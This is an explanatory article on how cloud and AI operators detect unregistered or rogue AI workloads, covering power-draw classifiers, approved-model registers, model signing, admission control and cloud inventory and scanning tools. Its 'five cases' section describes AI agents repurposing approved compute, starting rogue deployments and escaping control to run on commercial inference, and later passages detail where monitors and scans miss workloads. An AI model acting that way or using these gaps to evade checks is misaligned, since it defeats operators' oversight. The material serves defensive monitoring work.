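# How operators detect unregistered or rogue AI workloads in cloud datacenters

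## What an unregistered AI workload is and who could notice it

An unregistered AI workload is an AI program running on datacenter machines that isn't on the list of models and jobs approved by the people responsible for those machines. Most have mundane causes, such as an engineer starting a model for a demonstration without declaring it, or a team leaving an old model running after its project ends. In more serious cases, an intruder can use stolen credentials to run models at a company's expense, or an AI agent can use its machines for something nobody approved. Operators can look for all of these with the same tools, mainly the inventories, logs and bills used in ordinary cloud security, plus some newer research on recognizing a running model from its power draw.

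A datacenter is a building that houses computers and supplies them with power, cooling and network connections. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of how companies that rent out computing could help regulate AI, calls a single computer a "node" and a group of linked nodes a "cluster". AI datacenters differ from others mainly in having a large number of accelerators with fast links between them. Accelerators are chips that do many simple calculations in parallel, and the most familiar is the GPU (graphics processing unit).

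A workload is any program, or group of programs, that uses this hardware. AI workloads divide mainly into training and inference. Training changes a model's weights, the file of learned numbers that the model needs to run. Each training step passes data through the model (the forward pass), works out how each weight contributed to the error (the backward pass) and adjusts the weights (the optimizer update). Inference runs the model with its weights fixed and needs only the forward pass. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that the optimizer update is what makes training stand out most in a GPU's power draw.

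An agent is an AI model that acts through tools, for instance by running code or starting cloud jobs. It normally runs on more than one machine. Redwood Research's *A basic systems architecture for AI agents that do autonomous research* separates the inference server, which runs the model, from the execution server, which runs the agent's commands. When someone uses Claude as an agent on a laptop, the commands run on the laptop while the weights stay in a datacenter. An investigator therefore needs logs from both the inference server and the execution server.

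The operator is whoever is responsible for a given set of machines or accounts. The register is the operator's list of approved models and jobs, and each entry has an owner, a purpose and limits. A workload with no matching entry is unregistered, whatever the reason. A workload is rogue if an agent, an intruder or an insider started or redirected it against the operator's rules. A workload can be both, but a forgotten demonstration is unregistered and probably harmless, and a hijacked job is rogue even if it has a valid entry.

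### From the power supply to the model server

Every calculation draws current, which a meter on the building's supply or a probe around a GPU's power cable can record from moment to moment. The readings don't show whose program is running, but they can help distinguish kinds of computing. With a probe on a single NVIDIA H200 GPU, Gargiulo and Kulp separated training, inference and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy, on models absent from their classifier's training data. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used simulated power readings for a whole facility and detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs where the operator had declared inference.

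GPUs also measure their own power draw, temperature, clock speed and data transfer, and counters on the chip track which cores are busy and how much data moves to and from memory. But software on the machine reads these numbers, and whoever controls that software could forge them or replay old ones, as Gargiulo and Kulp point out. An outside probe avoids this problem but requires physical access. Network equipment also records how much traffic passes between nodes and how much leaves the building.

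A physical server usually runs a hypervisor, software that divides it into virtual machines, each with its own operating system and isolated code and data. Records at this level show which customer had which virtual machine, on what hardware and for how long. A customer can also rent "bare metal", a whole server without a hypervisor. The customer then manages all the software on the server, and the company that owns it keeps control of the network.

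A scheduler assigns jobs to machines and records who requested each job. Large installations often have two schedulers. The cloud company's scheduler assigns machines to customer accounts, and the customer's own scheduler divides those machines among its staff. An employee's name and project usually appear only in the customer's records.

A job often runs inside a container, a package containing a program and the libraries it needs. Monitoring the container reveals its name, the processes it starts, the files it opens and the addresses it contacts. *Threats to AI infrastructure*, guidance from the security vendor Red Canary, recommends watching for AI tools that start command shells or open stored credentials.

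The model server is at the top. This program loads the weights into memory and answers requests, and its logs can include the model's name, the account behind each request, the prompt and the reply. Red Canary also suggests using a model proxy, an intermediate server that logs every request before it reaches a model.

The higher layers reveal far more about a workload, but an operator can rely on them less. A model server's log could answer almost any question about the workload if someone has turned logging on and set the log to be sent somewhere central. Quite possibly nobody has done this for an unregistered server. The electricity meter records power use whether or not logging is set up.

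### What three kinds of operator can read

A cloud provider owns or runs machines and rents them to customers, called tenants. An AI developer may be a provider, a tenant, or both. The table shows the usual arrangement.

| Layer | Cloud provider | Tenant | AI developer on its own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power supply | Yes | No | Yes |
| GPU telemetry | Sometimes, and less on bare metal | Yes, on the machines it rents | Yes |
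| Network traffic | Across the facility | To and from its own machines | Yes |
| Hypervisor and machine allocation | Yes | Only the records for its own account | Yes |
| Scheduler | Its own, not the tenant's | Its own | Yes |
| Container | Not normally | Yes | Yes |
| Model server | Only for models it serves itself | Yes | Yes |

The provider's column relies largely on *Governing Through the Cloud*, which draws on published privacy policies and interviews with six providers between October 2023 and February 2024. Providers already collected customers' identities, billing data, power consumption and traffic between nodes, and some also collected GPU utilisation. By design, they could not normally retain or inspect customers' code and data. Billing data are the hardest of these records for a customer to falsify, because the provider itself counts the machines and hours. Confidential computing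 further limits what the provider can see by using hardware protection to keep a workload's memory unreadable to the machine's owner.

A tenant sees nearly the reverse. It can inspect its own containers, model servers and users, and it is usually responsible for deciding who gets access to what. It cannot put a probe on the power cable, and it depends on the provider for the record of which machines its account started. The tenant also holds the register, so a provider may see 64 GPUs running all weekend in a tenant's account and have no way of knowing whether the tenant approved them. The tenant could check immediately but may not have looked.

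For an AI developer, the concern is often internal deployment, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines as making an AI system available exclusively to the organisation that develops it. Such a developer is an unusually large tenant when it rents machines, but when it owns them it can read every layer. That gives it the best technical position of the three but the weakest outside check. Its full access to the logs helps little if the staff reading them don't want to find anything, and *Governing Through the Cloud* notes that when the developer and compute provider are the same entity, there is no independent provider to verify what the developer reports.

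### Five cases

The simplest case is an undeclared staff deployment, in which an employee with legitimate access starts a model on company machines. The account is genuine, the scheduler has the job under the right name, and the department pays the bill, so only the register entry is missing. The first sign is therefore likely to be an ordinary job, model server or block of GPU-hours (one GPU allocated or busy for one hour) that matches nothing on the approved list. If staff normally reach models through a proxy, a model process whose requests bypass it is another sign.

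An intruder who hijacks an account uses stolen credentials to start machines through the provider's normal interface. The request is recorded under a real user's name, but nobody approved it. The first trace should appear in the administrative log, which records changes to cloud resources, as new machines or permissions that the named user cannot explain. If nobody reads that log, the first trace appears in the bill. If the intruder hijacks a server instead, they run a program on a machine already assigned to someone else's job, so the scheduler has no record of the new work. The earliest signs are then an unfamiliar process, an odd outgoing connection, or a GPU that is busy when no job should be using it.

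A tenant running something other than what it declared has an account, a contract and properly allocated machines, but no accurate declaration. For example, it may have declared inference but be training a model. Because the provider cannot read the code, its first clue would be a pattern of power use, GPU use or traffic between nodes that does not fit inference. Large training runs tend to keep their accelerators steadily busy, exchange data between nodes in regular patterns and communicate little with the outside world. The provider can only spot a mismatch if someone asked the tenant for a declaration. *Governing Through the Cloud* proposes that providers could collect declarations, but does not describe this as current practice. It also warns that even a 5% error rate may be too high if a false positive means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

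An agent that repurposes its compute is harder to find, because its job is already in the register and its machines and credentials were approved. The missing record is an instruction or approval for the task it is now doing. The first trace will probably appear on the execution server or the network, as a process unrelated to the assigned work, a new cloud job under the agent's credentials, or a connection to an unexpected address. Scientific American reported that unusual network traffic led staff at the UK's AI Security Institute to declare an incident involving agents under test. An agent might not need the operator's GPUs. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect an AI system that has escaped control, describes an agent that keeps itself running on inference from commercial providers. In that case, the evidence would be in request patterns and unexplained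 inference costs.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed the risk of rogue deployments in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It defines a rogue deployment as "a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission". METR examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust against security and monitoring. This conclusion is a judgement about capability and opportunity, not a count of deployments found, and the companies could redact non-public information. It applies to early 2026, and METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially within months.

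The fifth case is a copy of the weights running outside the approved service. The model may well be registered, but this copy is not, and its activity does not appear in the approved service's request logs. The best early trace is the read of the weights file before the copy runs. That read should appear in the data-access log, which records reads and writes of stored data, and a large transfer out of the operator's environment may follow. A copy that stays inside also has to occupy GPU memory. Once a copy has left, the operator can no longer observe it, and any further evidence is in other companies' bills, storage and network records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) concludes that monitoring inference means monitoring every instance of it, which looks feasible only if the weights stay in a small number of known and very well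 secured places.

### Comparing the approved with the observed

In all five cases somebody compares a list of what should be running with a list of what is running. *Automation Support for Security Assessments*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), applies this old computer security idea to hardware. Tools continuously collect the "actual state", meaning the devices on a network, including virtual machines, and the dates each was first and last detected. The organisation maintains the "desired state", an inventory that gives each device's identity, its manager and the start and end dates of its authorisation. A device that appears only in the actual state is unauthorised, while one that appears only in the desired state is missing, which may also be a security risk. Because a registered machine can do unregistered work, AI workloads also require a comparison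 of behaviour, which the overview volume of the same NIST series adds to the comparison of state.

The method fails without warning if the observed list is incomplete, because nothing on an unmonitored cluster can produce a mismatch. NIST therefore asks organisations to establish how much of the network they monitor as well as what they found on it.

Gaps in the approved list are usually, but not always, easier to notice because they cause false alarms. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested this on one GPU running a small language model. He recorded the current that the GPU drew while idle and during inference, then fitted a detector to those recordings alone to flag anything different. With complete recordings, the detector caught all 188 scored episodes of hidden training, after a median of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours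 of declared work. When he left the idle GPU out of the recordings, the detector was in alarm for 99.97% of the GPU's idle time.

Next, he still gave the detector no idle recordings to learn from, but he included some in the separate set that fixes the alarm threshold. The threshold rose to accommodate this unfamiliar but legitimate work, and the monitor missed all 188 episodes while raising no alarms on declared work. Recordings that already contained training could cause the same silent failure. This is one small experiment, but the same problem seems likely with registers and job logs. A security team with an incomplete register gets constant alerts about legitimate jobs. If it loosens the rules instead of completing the register, those alerts stop, but so do alerts about the jobs it wanted to catch.

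Even two complete lists do not help when the workload runs under an approved entry, as with the repurposed agent, the hijacked server and the tenant with a false declaration. A broad entry such as "Research cluster, 500 GPUs, model development" will match nearly anything that its owners, or someone with their password, choose to run. An entry that names one model, one container, a weekly limit on GPU-hours and the network addresses the job may contact will match much less. But engineers routinely change all of those things, and every change they don't register causes a false alarm.

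## Keeping a register of approved models and jobs

Engineers have to keep each register entry up to date, so it should include only details that somebody can later compare with a log, a file or a bill. The two entries below include only such details. Both belong to an invented company that runs an invented model called Heron.

| Field | Model server | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number and name | M-412, staff assistant | A-087, test repair |
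| Model and version | Heron 30B, version 2.3, fine-tuned from version 2.0 | Calls Heron 2.3 through M-412, holds no weights |
| Hash and signature | Hash of the model's file list, with the release team's signature | Hash of the agent's container image, with the build system's signature |
| Owner | Dana Okafor (deputy: Tom Reyes) | Luis Brandt (deputy: Mei Lin) |
| Purpose | Answer requests from staff and approved agents, inference only | Diagnose failed software tests and propose fixes |
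| Account | svc-assistant | agent-test-repair |
| Permitted machines | Eight named GPUs in cluster B | Two GPUs in cluster D |
| Permitted data | Heron 2.3 weights, read only | One code repository and its test logs |
| Compute budget | 1,344 GPU-hours a week | 40 GPU-hours and 20 million tokens a week |
| Network destinations | The internal model proxy | The model proxy and the code repository |
| May start | Nothing | Test jobs in cluster D |
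| Expiry date | 31 March 2027 | 30 November 2026 |

Suppose an analyst finds a server called "staff assistant" running in cluster C. Its register entry allows it only in cluster B, so she hashes the weights on disk. If the hash matches the registered one, someone is running the approved model in an unapproved place, perhaps because cluster B failed. Otherwise, someone may be running a different model under an approved name. She can ask Okafor, or Reyes if Okafor is away or under suspicion herself.

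The server's budget is eight GPUs for all 168 hours of the week, or 1,344 GPU-hours. If the bill for this entry is 1,600 GPU-hours, at least 256 of them came from other GPUs. Operators can't use the budget to detect misuse of the approved eight, because it already lets them run all week. The entry's "inference only" restriction helps operators detect such misuse, since training on those GPUs would change their power draw.

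Suppose a network log shows that the agent connected to a cloud provider's interface for starting machines. That address is not among its permitted destinations, and the agent may start only test jobs, so either mismatch would justify stopping it. If the agent has read a folder of weights, checking this against the data field in its register entry shows that somebody gave its account too much access. The token budget limits how much thinking the agent can do on someone else's GPUs (tokens are the pieces of text a model reads and writes).

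Purpose is the hardest field to check automatically, because a person has to read the agent's commands and decide whether they relate to failed tests. The expiry date is the easiest, and a forgotten workload that runs past it triggers an alert.

### Hashing and signing a model file

Anyone can rename a file "Heron 2.3", so the entry needs a hash as well as a name. A hash function computes a short, fixed-length value from a file of any size. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one bit gives a completely different hash. There are 2^256 (about 10^77) possible values, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files that have the same hash.

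A signature adds proof of who vouched for the file. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a format that covers a whole model at once:

1. The signing tool hashes every file in the model's folder, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.
2. It puts the hashes in a list called a manifest.
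3. It computes a signature over the manifest, using a private key that only the signer holds.
4. It saves the result as a separate file and leaves the model's own files unchanged.
5. Before anyone loads the model, a verification tool hashes the files again and compares them with the manifest. It also uses the signer's public key to check that the signature fits the manifest.

If someone alters the weights, their hash will no longer match the one in the manifest. If they also edit the manifest, its signature will no longer match, and they can't produce a valid one without the private key.

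Someone who alters a model could sign it with their own key, so the verifier has to specify whose signature to accept. A company can issue its own signing certificates or use Sigstore, an open-source system that ties a signature to a login identity, so the signer has no long-lived key to guard.

Engineers often change a model before they run it. They may fine-tune it, which trains it further and alters the weights, or compress it, which stores each weight in fewer bits. Heron's 30 billion weights, for example, take up 60 GB at 16 bits each and 15 GB at 4 bits. Both fine-tuning and compression change the bytes in the weights file and therefore its hash, even if the new copy answers almost exactly as the old one did. Comparing the hashes can't show that the two models are related, even if the copy was trained for only a single step.

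Some fine-tuning methods don't modify the original files but save the changes in a small extra file called an adapter. The hashes of those original files still match even though the model behaves differently, so the entry has to list the adapter too.

Hashes can therefore confirm that a model is an approved one, but they are a poor way to search a datacenter for copies of a particular model. An operator should treat every unknown hash as unregistered and give each fine-tuned or compressed version its own entry, linked to its parent. NIST's draft *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025) gives another reason for separate entries, which is that even small changes can introduce risks that nobody can predict without making and testing the change.

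An employee who downloads a genuine signed model and runs it without telling anyone will pass the signature check, and only the register will show that nobody approved the job. Signing also covers files at rest but not what the model later produces, as Sharif points out in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body. A check that succeeded at nine o'clock doesn't prove which model answered a request at ten. Hardware attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about the software it has loaded, can narrow that gap.

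### Bills of materials and current signing practice

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software in an AI system. The two main formats are CycloneDX, from the software security non-profit OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. Both began as formats for listing software components, and their maintainers later added models and datasets. CycloneDX treats a model as a type of component and can attach a model card, which describes the model's intended use and limitations. SPDX can also record relationships, such as which dataset trained which model.

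The bill for the staff assistant would list Heron 2.3, its parent version, the fine-tuning data and the libraries in the container. If one of those libraries turns out to have a security hole, the company can search all its bills to find the affected workloads. But a bill doesn't normally include a GPU budget or a set of permitted machines, so it can accompany a register entry but not replace it. Sharif also notes that both formats document a model's lineage without cryptographically verifying it. A company relying on the bill therefore has to trust whoever recorded that version 2.3 came from version 2.0.

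Microsoft's *Enable Defender for Cloud AI security posture management* uses the same term, "AI bill of materials", but for a list of what a product finds when it scans cloud accounts. An operator shouldn't copy such a list straight into the register, because any unregistered workload that the scan found would then count as approved.

Model signing is available, but many models are still unsigned. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. HiddenLayer, a security vendor that helped write the specification, names Google's Kaggle as another adopter. IBM offers signatures for its Granite models, but IBM's *Signature verification* calls the feature experimental and warns of breaking changes.

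An operator who wants to use an unsigned model can review it, hash it and sign it with a company key. The signature identifies the exact copy the reviewer approved, though it can't prove where the model came from.

### Refusing a job that has no entry

A register is much harder to ignore when a job can't start unless it is listed there. Operators can enforce this through admission control, a check that the scheduler or container platform makes after someone asks to start a job and before it runs. In Kubernetes, a widely used container platform, this check comes after the platform has established who is asking and whether they may make this kind of request.

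Suppose Brandt's agent requests two GPUs for up to six hours. The platform first verifies the signature on the container image. It then looks up entry A-087, confirms that the entry has a named owner and hasn't expired, and checks that the account and machines in the request match those in the entry. Finally, it checks the quota. The agent has used 31 of its 40 GPU-hours this week, and this job could bring the total to 43, so the platform refuses it. The platform could instead start the job with a limit of four and a half hours. Either way, before a job starts, the platform has to count its requested hours against the quota. Otherwise, several jobs could each pass the check and together exceed the quota.

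Refusing unsigned software is a well-established idea. FedRAMP's *Configuration Management*, from the US government programme that authorises cloud services for federal agencies, includes a NIST control called CM-14, which requires an organisation to block the installation of components it selects unless they carry a signature it recognises and approves. FedRAMP accepts other integrity checks, such as hashes, where signatures aren't available. Model weights are covered only if the organisation selects them.

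The signature on a container image covers the program and its libraries, so a properly signed model server can still load unapproved weights from storage unless it also verifies the weights. Admission control also doesn't affect a process that someone starts directly on a machine without using the scheduler.

The operator can block a job that fails these checks, or let it start and send an alert. If a cluster receives 500 legitimate jobs a day and 2% have a missing or mistyped entry, blocking stops ten jobs a day. If each takes a researcher 45 minutes to fix, the company loses seven and a half hours of researchers' time, and the experiments wait until the next day. With alerts, the researchers can keep working, but the security team receives ten false alarms a day, and any genuinely unregistered job runs until somebody reads the alert. A forgotten demonstration would waste some GPU-hours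 in that time, but a job that copies restricted weights may finish before anyone can stop it.

Blocking can also make the register less reliable. If a new entry takes three days to approve, a researcher with a deadline will probably borrow a colleague's entry. The job then passes every check under the wrong name, which is worse for an investigator than a job with no entry. Fast registration therefore matters about as much as strictness.

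Blocking unregistered jobs seems sensible where jobs change rarely or mistakes have serious consequences, as with permanent model servers, agents and anything that reads restricted weights. For small research jobs, the platform could create a temporary register entry from the job request. The entry would take the owner's name from the login, allow perhaps eight GPU-hours, give no access to restricted weights and expire after a day. Researchers could start work immediately, and the security team would still know who owned each job.

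An operator can run the same rules in alert-only mode for a few weeks before enforcing them, and count the legitimate jobs they would have blocked. The operator also has to decide what the platform does when the checking service fails. If it refuses all new jobs, one fault can stop new work across the cluster. If it accepts them, the operator needs to check them afterwards.

### What NIST asks for

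NIST's established guidance on inventories predates the current concern with AI. In SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, CM-8 requires an inventory of all the components in a system. In the version that FedRAMP publishes, the inventory must reflect the system accurately and count nothing twice. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-8* reproduces NIST's suggestions for what to record, which include the software's owner and version number and the machine's name and network address. The organisation decides what to record and how often to review it, so an operator could arguably satisfy CM-8 without recording weights hashes or GPU budgets.

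NIST's draft Cybersecurity AI Profile is more specific. It recommends that inventories include AI models, agents, data, keys and programming interfaces, together with their integrations and permissions. But this recommendation appears in the column about using AI for cyber defence. In the column about securing AI systems, NIST says only that standard practices apply, and warns that AI inside purchased products can be hard to identify. NIST does not explicitly tell operators there to list every model they run.

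Other parts of the NIST profile fit the example entries well. NIST advises organisations to give AI systems unique, traceable identities and to grant agents only the permissions their role requires. It also suggests separating internal network traffic by whether people, ordinary automation or AI tools generated it. Together with a list of permitted destinations, this separation would make it easier to spot an agent's unexpected connection.

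A separate NIST (2026) outline of controls for predictive AI (systems that forecast or classify) comes closest to the permitted-machines and permitted-data fields. NIST suggests giving training pipelines, inference services and monitoring agents their own identities, and restricting service accounts to specific datasets, model files and compute resources.

Both AI documents are still drafts. NIST (2026) counted more than 1,400 comments on the profile, and NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* lists its status as "Reviewing Comments". "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the term that an executive order of September 2026 requires federal agencies to use in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The controls project has also been renamed. NIST had planned to publish the first full drafts of the controls by the third fiscal quarter of 2026, which ended in June, but the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control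 Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still offered only the January outline when NIST updated it on 20 October.

### How registers go wrong

The most common failure is a stale entry. If Okafor changes teams in December and her old colleagues shut down the staff assistant in January, entry M-412 remains valid until 31 March, and anyone who can use its account can start a model server that appears approved. Periodic reviews are slow to catch this. Tarleton State University's *CM-8*, for instance, requires a review once a year, so an entry that becomes wrong the day after a review could stay wrong for nearly twelve months. The company could shorten that period by suspending an entry when its owner leaves the team or when no matching workload has run for 30 days.

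A service account is a login for software, and teams often share one for convenience. If eight engineers and four pipelines all use "svc-research", the log shows the account name but not which person or program used it. An investigator then has to question all eight engineers and look for other logs that might narrow it down. NIST SP 800-53 has long included restrictions on shared and group accounts. Separate accounts would identify each engineer and pipeline in the log, but the team would have to create and maintain twelve accounts instead of one.

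Research exemptions usually begin with a reasonable complaint that registration slows down experiments. If the operator then exempts the whole research cluster, the register no longer covers the place where people try the most new things. The operator can measure this gap by calculating the share of GPU-hours that run under exemptions. If the share is 60%, the register can account for only 40% of the compute, even if every other job matches an entry. An exemption can still have an owner, a GPU-hour limit and an expiry date without requiring researchers to describe each experiment in advance.

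The newest problem is agents that act under an employee's identity. The quickest way for an employee to set up an agent is to let it use their own login, which gives it all their permissions, including any access to model weights. When a log shows that the employee's account read the weights, an analyst can't tell whether the employee, the agent or an intruder with the password did it. In a post drawing on public comments about agent identity, NIST treats this use of logins as a new form of password sharing, which security staff have long warned against.

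Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, propose a NIST project on giving agents their own identities and linking each one to the person it acts for. They list several existing standards that could help. SPIFFE issues cryptographic identities to running programs, so the agent could prove that it is "agent-test-repair". OAuth issues tokens that grant limited permissions, so Brandt could let the agent read one repository without handing over the rest of his access. SCIM creates, updates and revokes accounts across systems, which would help the company withdraw the agent's access on 30 November. If the logs record both identities, the analyst can see whether the 2:14 request came from the agent or from Brandt, unless someone has stolen the agent's credentials.

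Standards for agent identity and permissions remain largely unsettled. Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for one task, and how to limit an agent's permissions when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses. NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* summarizes the comments but does not provide a finished practice guide.

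Agents that start other agents are harder to register. If Brandt's agent could launch fifty helpers that each lasted ten minutes, writing a separate entry for each by hand would be impractical. The company could instead set limits in A-087 on how many helpers the agent can start and how long each can run, and have the platform give each helper an identity that includes its parent's. Any helper without a registered parent would then count as unregistered. Someone would still have to read the other helpers' commands to find out whether they were doing the wrong work.

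## Finding the models that are actually running

An operator can search for running models in several ways that don't depend on registration. Every search misses something, so it makes sense to combine several, starting with those that take the fewest resources.

Suppose an engineer at the company that runs Heron rents a virtual machine with one GPU. She copies a compressed 15 GB version of the model onto it, starts a model server by hand and never registers the server. She uses a company account and isn't hiding anything, but some of the searches below would still miss her server.

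### Querying the cloud's resource list

The easiest search is a query to the cloud provider's management interface, which lists everything in an account, including virtual machines, disks, container clusters and managed AI services (models that the provider hosts and the customer calls over the network). The provider maintains this list, so it is usually up to date, and an operator can easily query it every hour. The operator can then filter the list for machine types with GPUs and compare the results with the register.

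The engineer's machine would be on that list, but only as a virtual machine with a GPU, so the operator couldn't tell from the list whether it was running a model or rendering video. The query also covers only the accounts that the operator knows about and has permission to read.

Google and Microsoft both sell products that try to identify AI workloads. The table draws on Google Cloud's documentation for AI Protection, Microsoft's documentation for Defender for Cloud (*AI security posture management*), and a Microsoft blog post, *Demystifying AI Security Posture Management* (chrisjeffreyuk, 2025). The blog post adds Microsoft Foundry and Google's Vertex AI to the three services in Microsoft's documentation.

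| | Google AI Protection | Microsoft Defender for Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Clouds | Google Cloud | Azure and AWS, with Google Cloud in preview |
| Data used to find AI | Cloud Monitoring data, records from AI management tools, calls to models, and machines or storage that process AI data | Managed AI services in connected accounts, plus source code and container images |
| Managed services | Google's Agent Platform and Gemini Enterprise | Azure OpenAI, Azure Machine Learning, Microsoft Foundry, Amazon Bedrock, Vertex AI (preview) |
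| Model installed by hand on a plain virtual machine | Possibly | Not through AI discovery, though a separate disk scan may list its software |

Google's "possibly" comes from its category of "inferred AI assets", which are general-purpose machines and storage that process AI data or workloads. The engineer's machine would belong there, but Google doesn't explain what evidence it uses to identify these assets. An operator would therefore have to install a harmless model by hand and see whether it appears.

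Other parts of Google's inventory rely on people declaring what they run. AI Protection identifies MCP servers, which connect models to tools, only if they are in Google's Agent Registry and someone has configured an extra interface in each project that hosts one. The inventory therefore misses unregistered servers, which are the ones the operator is looking for. If the operator activates the product for one project instead of the whole organisation, the dashboard shows only that project. The cheapest tier also doesn't detect Gemini models.

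Google also monitors how accounts use its managed AI services. It can raise an alert when an account uses an AI function for the first time or from a new place, or when a long-dormant service account becomes active. These alerts could help find a hijacked account, but the engineer's server runs on her own machine and doesn't need to call any managed service.

Microsoft provides a ready-made query, "AI workloads and models in use", which returns deployed models and details about each. Microsoft also claims that Defender provides "full visibility of AI workloads from code to cloud". That seems too strong, because Microsoft lists only managed services for automatic discovery, and the engineer didn't use any of them.

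The assets an analyst sees in Microsoft Defender depend on which portal she uses. In March 2026 Microsoft began a preview that added more AWS and Google Cloud resources, including AI services, to Defender's inventory. According to Microsoft's *What's new in Defender for Cloud features*, the Azure portal shows only assets with security issues, while the separate Defender portal shows all of them. An analyst who exports the list from the Azure portal could therefore miss an unregistered but well-configured model. Microsoft also warns that AWS accounts need new permissions before AI discovery works in them.

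AI discovery is available only in Defender's paid plan, which was listed at $5.11 per billable resource per month in the December 2025 post. At that rate, an operator with 2,000 billable resources would pay about $10,200 a month.

### Reading the bill

Cloud bills list machine types, hours, regions and accounts. If an engineer leaves a $3-an-hour machine on for a 30-day month, it adds $2,160 to the bill. The bill won't show what she was running, but the charge may lead someone in her department to ask.

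The finance team usually pays for every company account, including ones the security team has forgotten, so the bill can reveal accounts missing from the resource query. It also includes charges for calls to managed models, which don't run on the company's own GPUs. Detailed billing data typically arrive hours late, sometimes a day, so an operator can check them daily instead of waiting for the monthly invoice, which could let an intruder keep running workloads for several weeks.

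Bills are much less useful for finding undeclared models on GPUs that the company owns or has reserved for a year, because it pays the same amount whether the GPUs are idle or in use. Records of GPU use can reveal some of these models. A small model on a machine without a GPU may cost too little for anyone to notice, and a machine that an employee pays for with a personal card won't appear on the company's bill.

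### Searching disk snapshots

A resource list doesn't show what is inside a virtual machine, but an operator can copy the machine's disk and search the copy. Defender does this for machines on Azure, AWS and Google Cloud without installing anything on them. According to Microsoft, it takes a snapshot of the disk, reads the file system and the operating system's configuration, and then deletes the snapshot. The results include an inventory of installed software. If the engineer installed a common AI library or model server in the usual way, it may well be in that inventory, but an analyst would have to know to look for it.

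Microsoft doesn't list weights files among the things this scan looks for. Operators can write their own search, because weights files are very large and most use one of a few formats, such as safetensors or GGUF. The search would find the engineer's 15 GB file, though its hash wouldn't match the original Heron's because she compressed it. It would also find weights that nobody has run for a year, so the analyst still has to find out whether anyone is running the models it finds.

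According to Microsoft's *Enable agentless machine scanning*, the agentless scan runs once every 24 hours, on a schedule that customers can't change, and skips machines that are switched off. A machine that runs for four hours at a random time of day has about a one-in-six chance of being on when the scan happens. The scan will therefore miss most short jobs, even if it works perfectly.

Defender's coverage on Azure also depends on a machine's disks. If they total more than 4 TB, Defender scans only the disk with the operating system. It skips a machine entirely if any of its disks is an unsupported type, and two of Azure's high-performance types are unsupported. These limits may matter little for ordinary office software, but GPU machines often need large, fast disks for weights and training data. An operator should count how many of its GPU machines the scan covers, since the overall percentage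 could be high even if most of them are missing.

Microsoft also has a scanner for AI models, in preview since spring 2026. It covers models that staff have uploaded to Azure Machine Learning, and Microsoft says it checks them for malware, unsafe operations and exposed secrets. The engineer's model isn't stored there. Even if it were, a clean scan wouldn't show whether anyone had approved it.

### Inspecting processes and containers

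Inspecting the running machine provides much better evidence that a model is in use. Operators can install a sensor, a small monitoring program that reports each process as it starts. They can also run a script every few minutes that gets a list of processes from the operating system and uses the GPU's driver to find which of them are using GPU memory.

On the engineer's machine, either method should find a process under her login with the weights file open. The script would also show the process using around 15 GB of GPU memory or more. An analyst could then read the command that started the process and ask her about it.

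The main drawback is that the operator must install and maintain the sensor or script on every machine. Machines without it are probably also more likely to be unregistered, because an engineer who builds a machine by hand to avoid a slow standard process may skip both the register and the company's standard software, including the sensor. The operator can find these machines, at least in known accounts, by comparing the cloud's resource list with the list of machines that send reports. An intruder who controls a machine may also be able to interfere with its sensor, so the operator should investigate when a machine stops reporting.

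Containers are easier, because the container platform already lists what is running and which image each container came from. Defender's vulnerability checks on Amazon's and Google's Kubernetes services covered only images in an image registry until June 2026, when Microsoft began a preview that also checks images it finds in running containers.

Defender can also raise an alert when a running container departs from its original image, which *New innovations in Microsoft Defender* (parulseth, 2026) calls "binary drift detection". This should catch a model server that someone adds to a container after the container starts. It probably wouldn't catch an approved server loading different weights, because the weights are data and the program hasn't changed.

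Google's equivalent covers agents on its Agent Runtime service and was also in preview, according to the documentation. It looks for signs of an attack, such as a search for passwords or a cryptocurrency miner, so an agent doing unapproved but ordinary work might not trigger an alert. Microsoft offers a separate discovery feature for agents on supported staff computers, which could help when the commands run on a laptop and the model runs elsewhere.

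### Scanning for model servers

An operator can also send a request to every network address it owns to see whether a model server answers. If one does, a second harmless request can often get the names of its models. The scan should run from inside the company's network to find servers that staff can reach, and from outside to find those that anyone on the internet can reach.

Both scans would miss a server that accepts connections only from its own machine. Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own hardware, works this way by default, as SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* explains. If the engineer ran Ollama with its default settings, only a search of her machine would find the model server. Changing one setting would open it to other machines, and possibly to the whole internet.

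Many people have changed that setting. SentinelLABS, the research group of the security company SentinelOne, worked with the internet-scanning company Censys to count Ollama servers that anyone could reach. Over 293 days they found 175,108 different hosts in 130 countries. Sysdig, a cloud security company, reports that a Cisco survey corroborates the figure.

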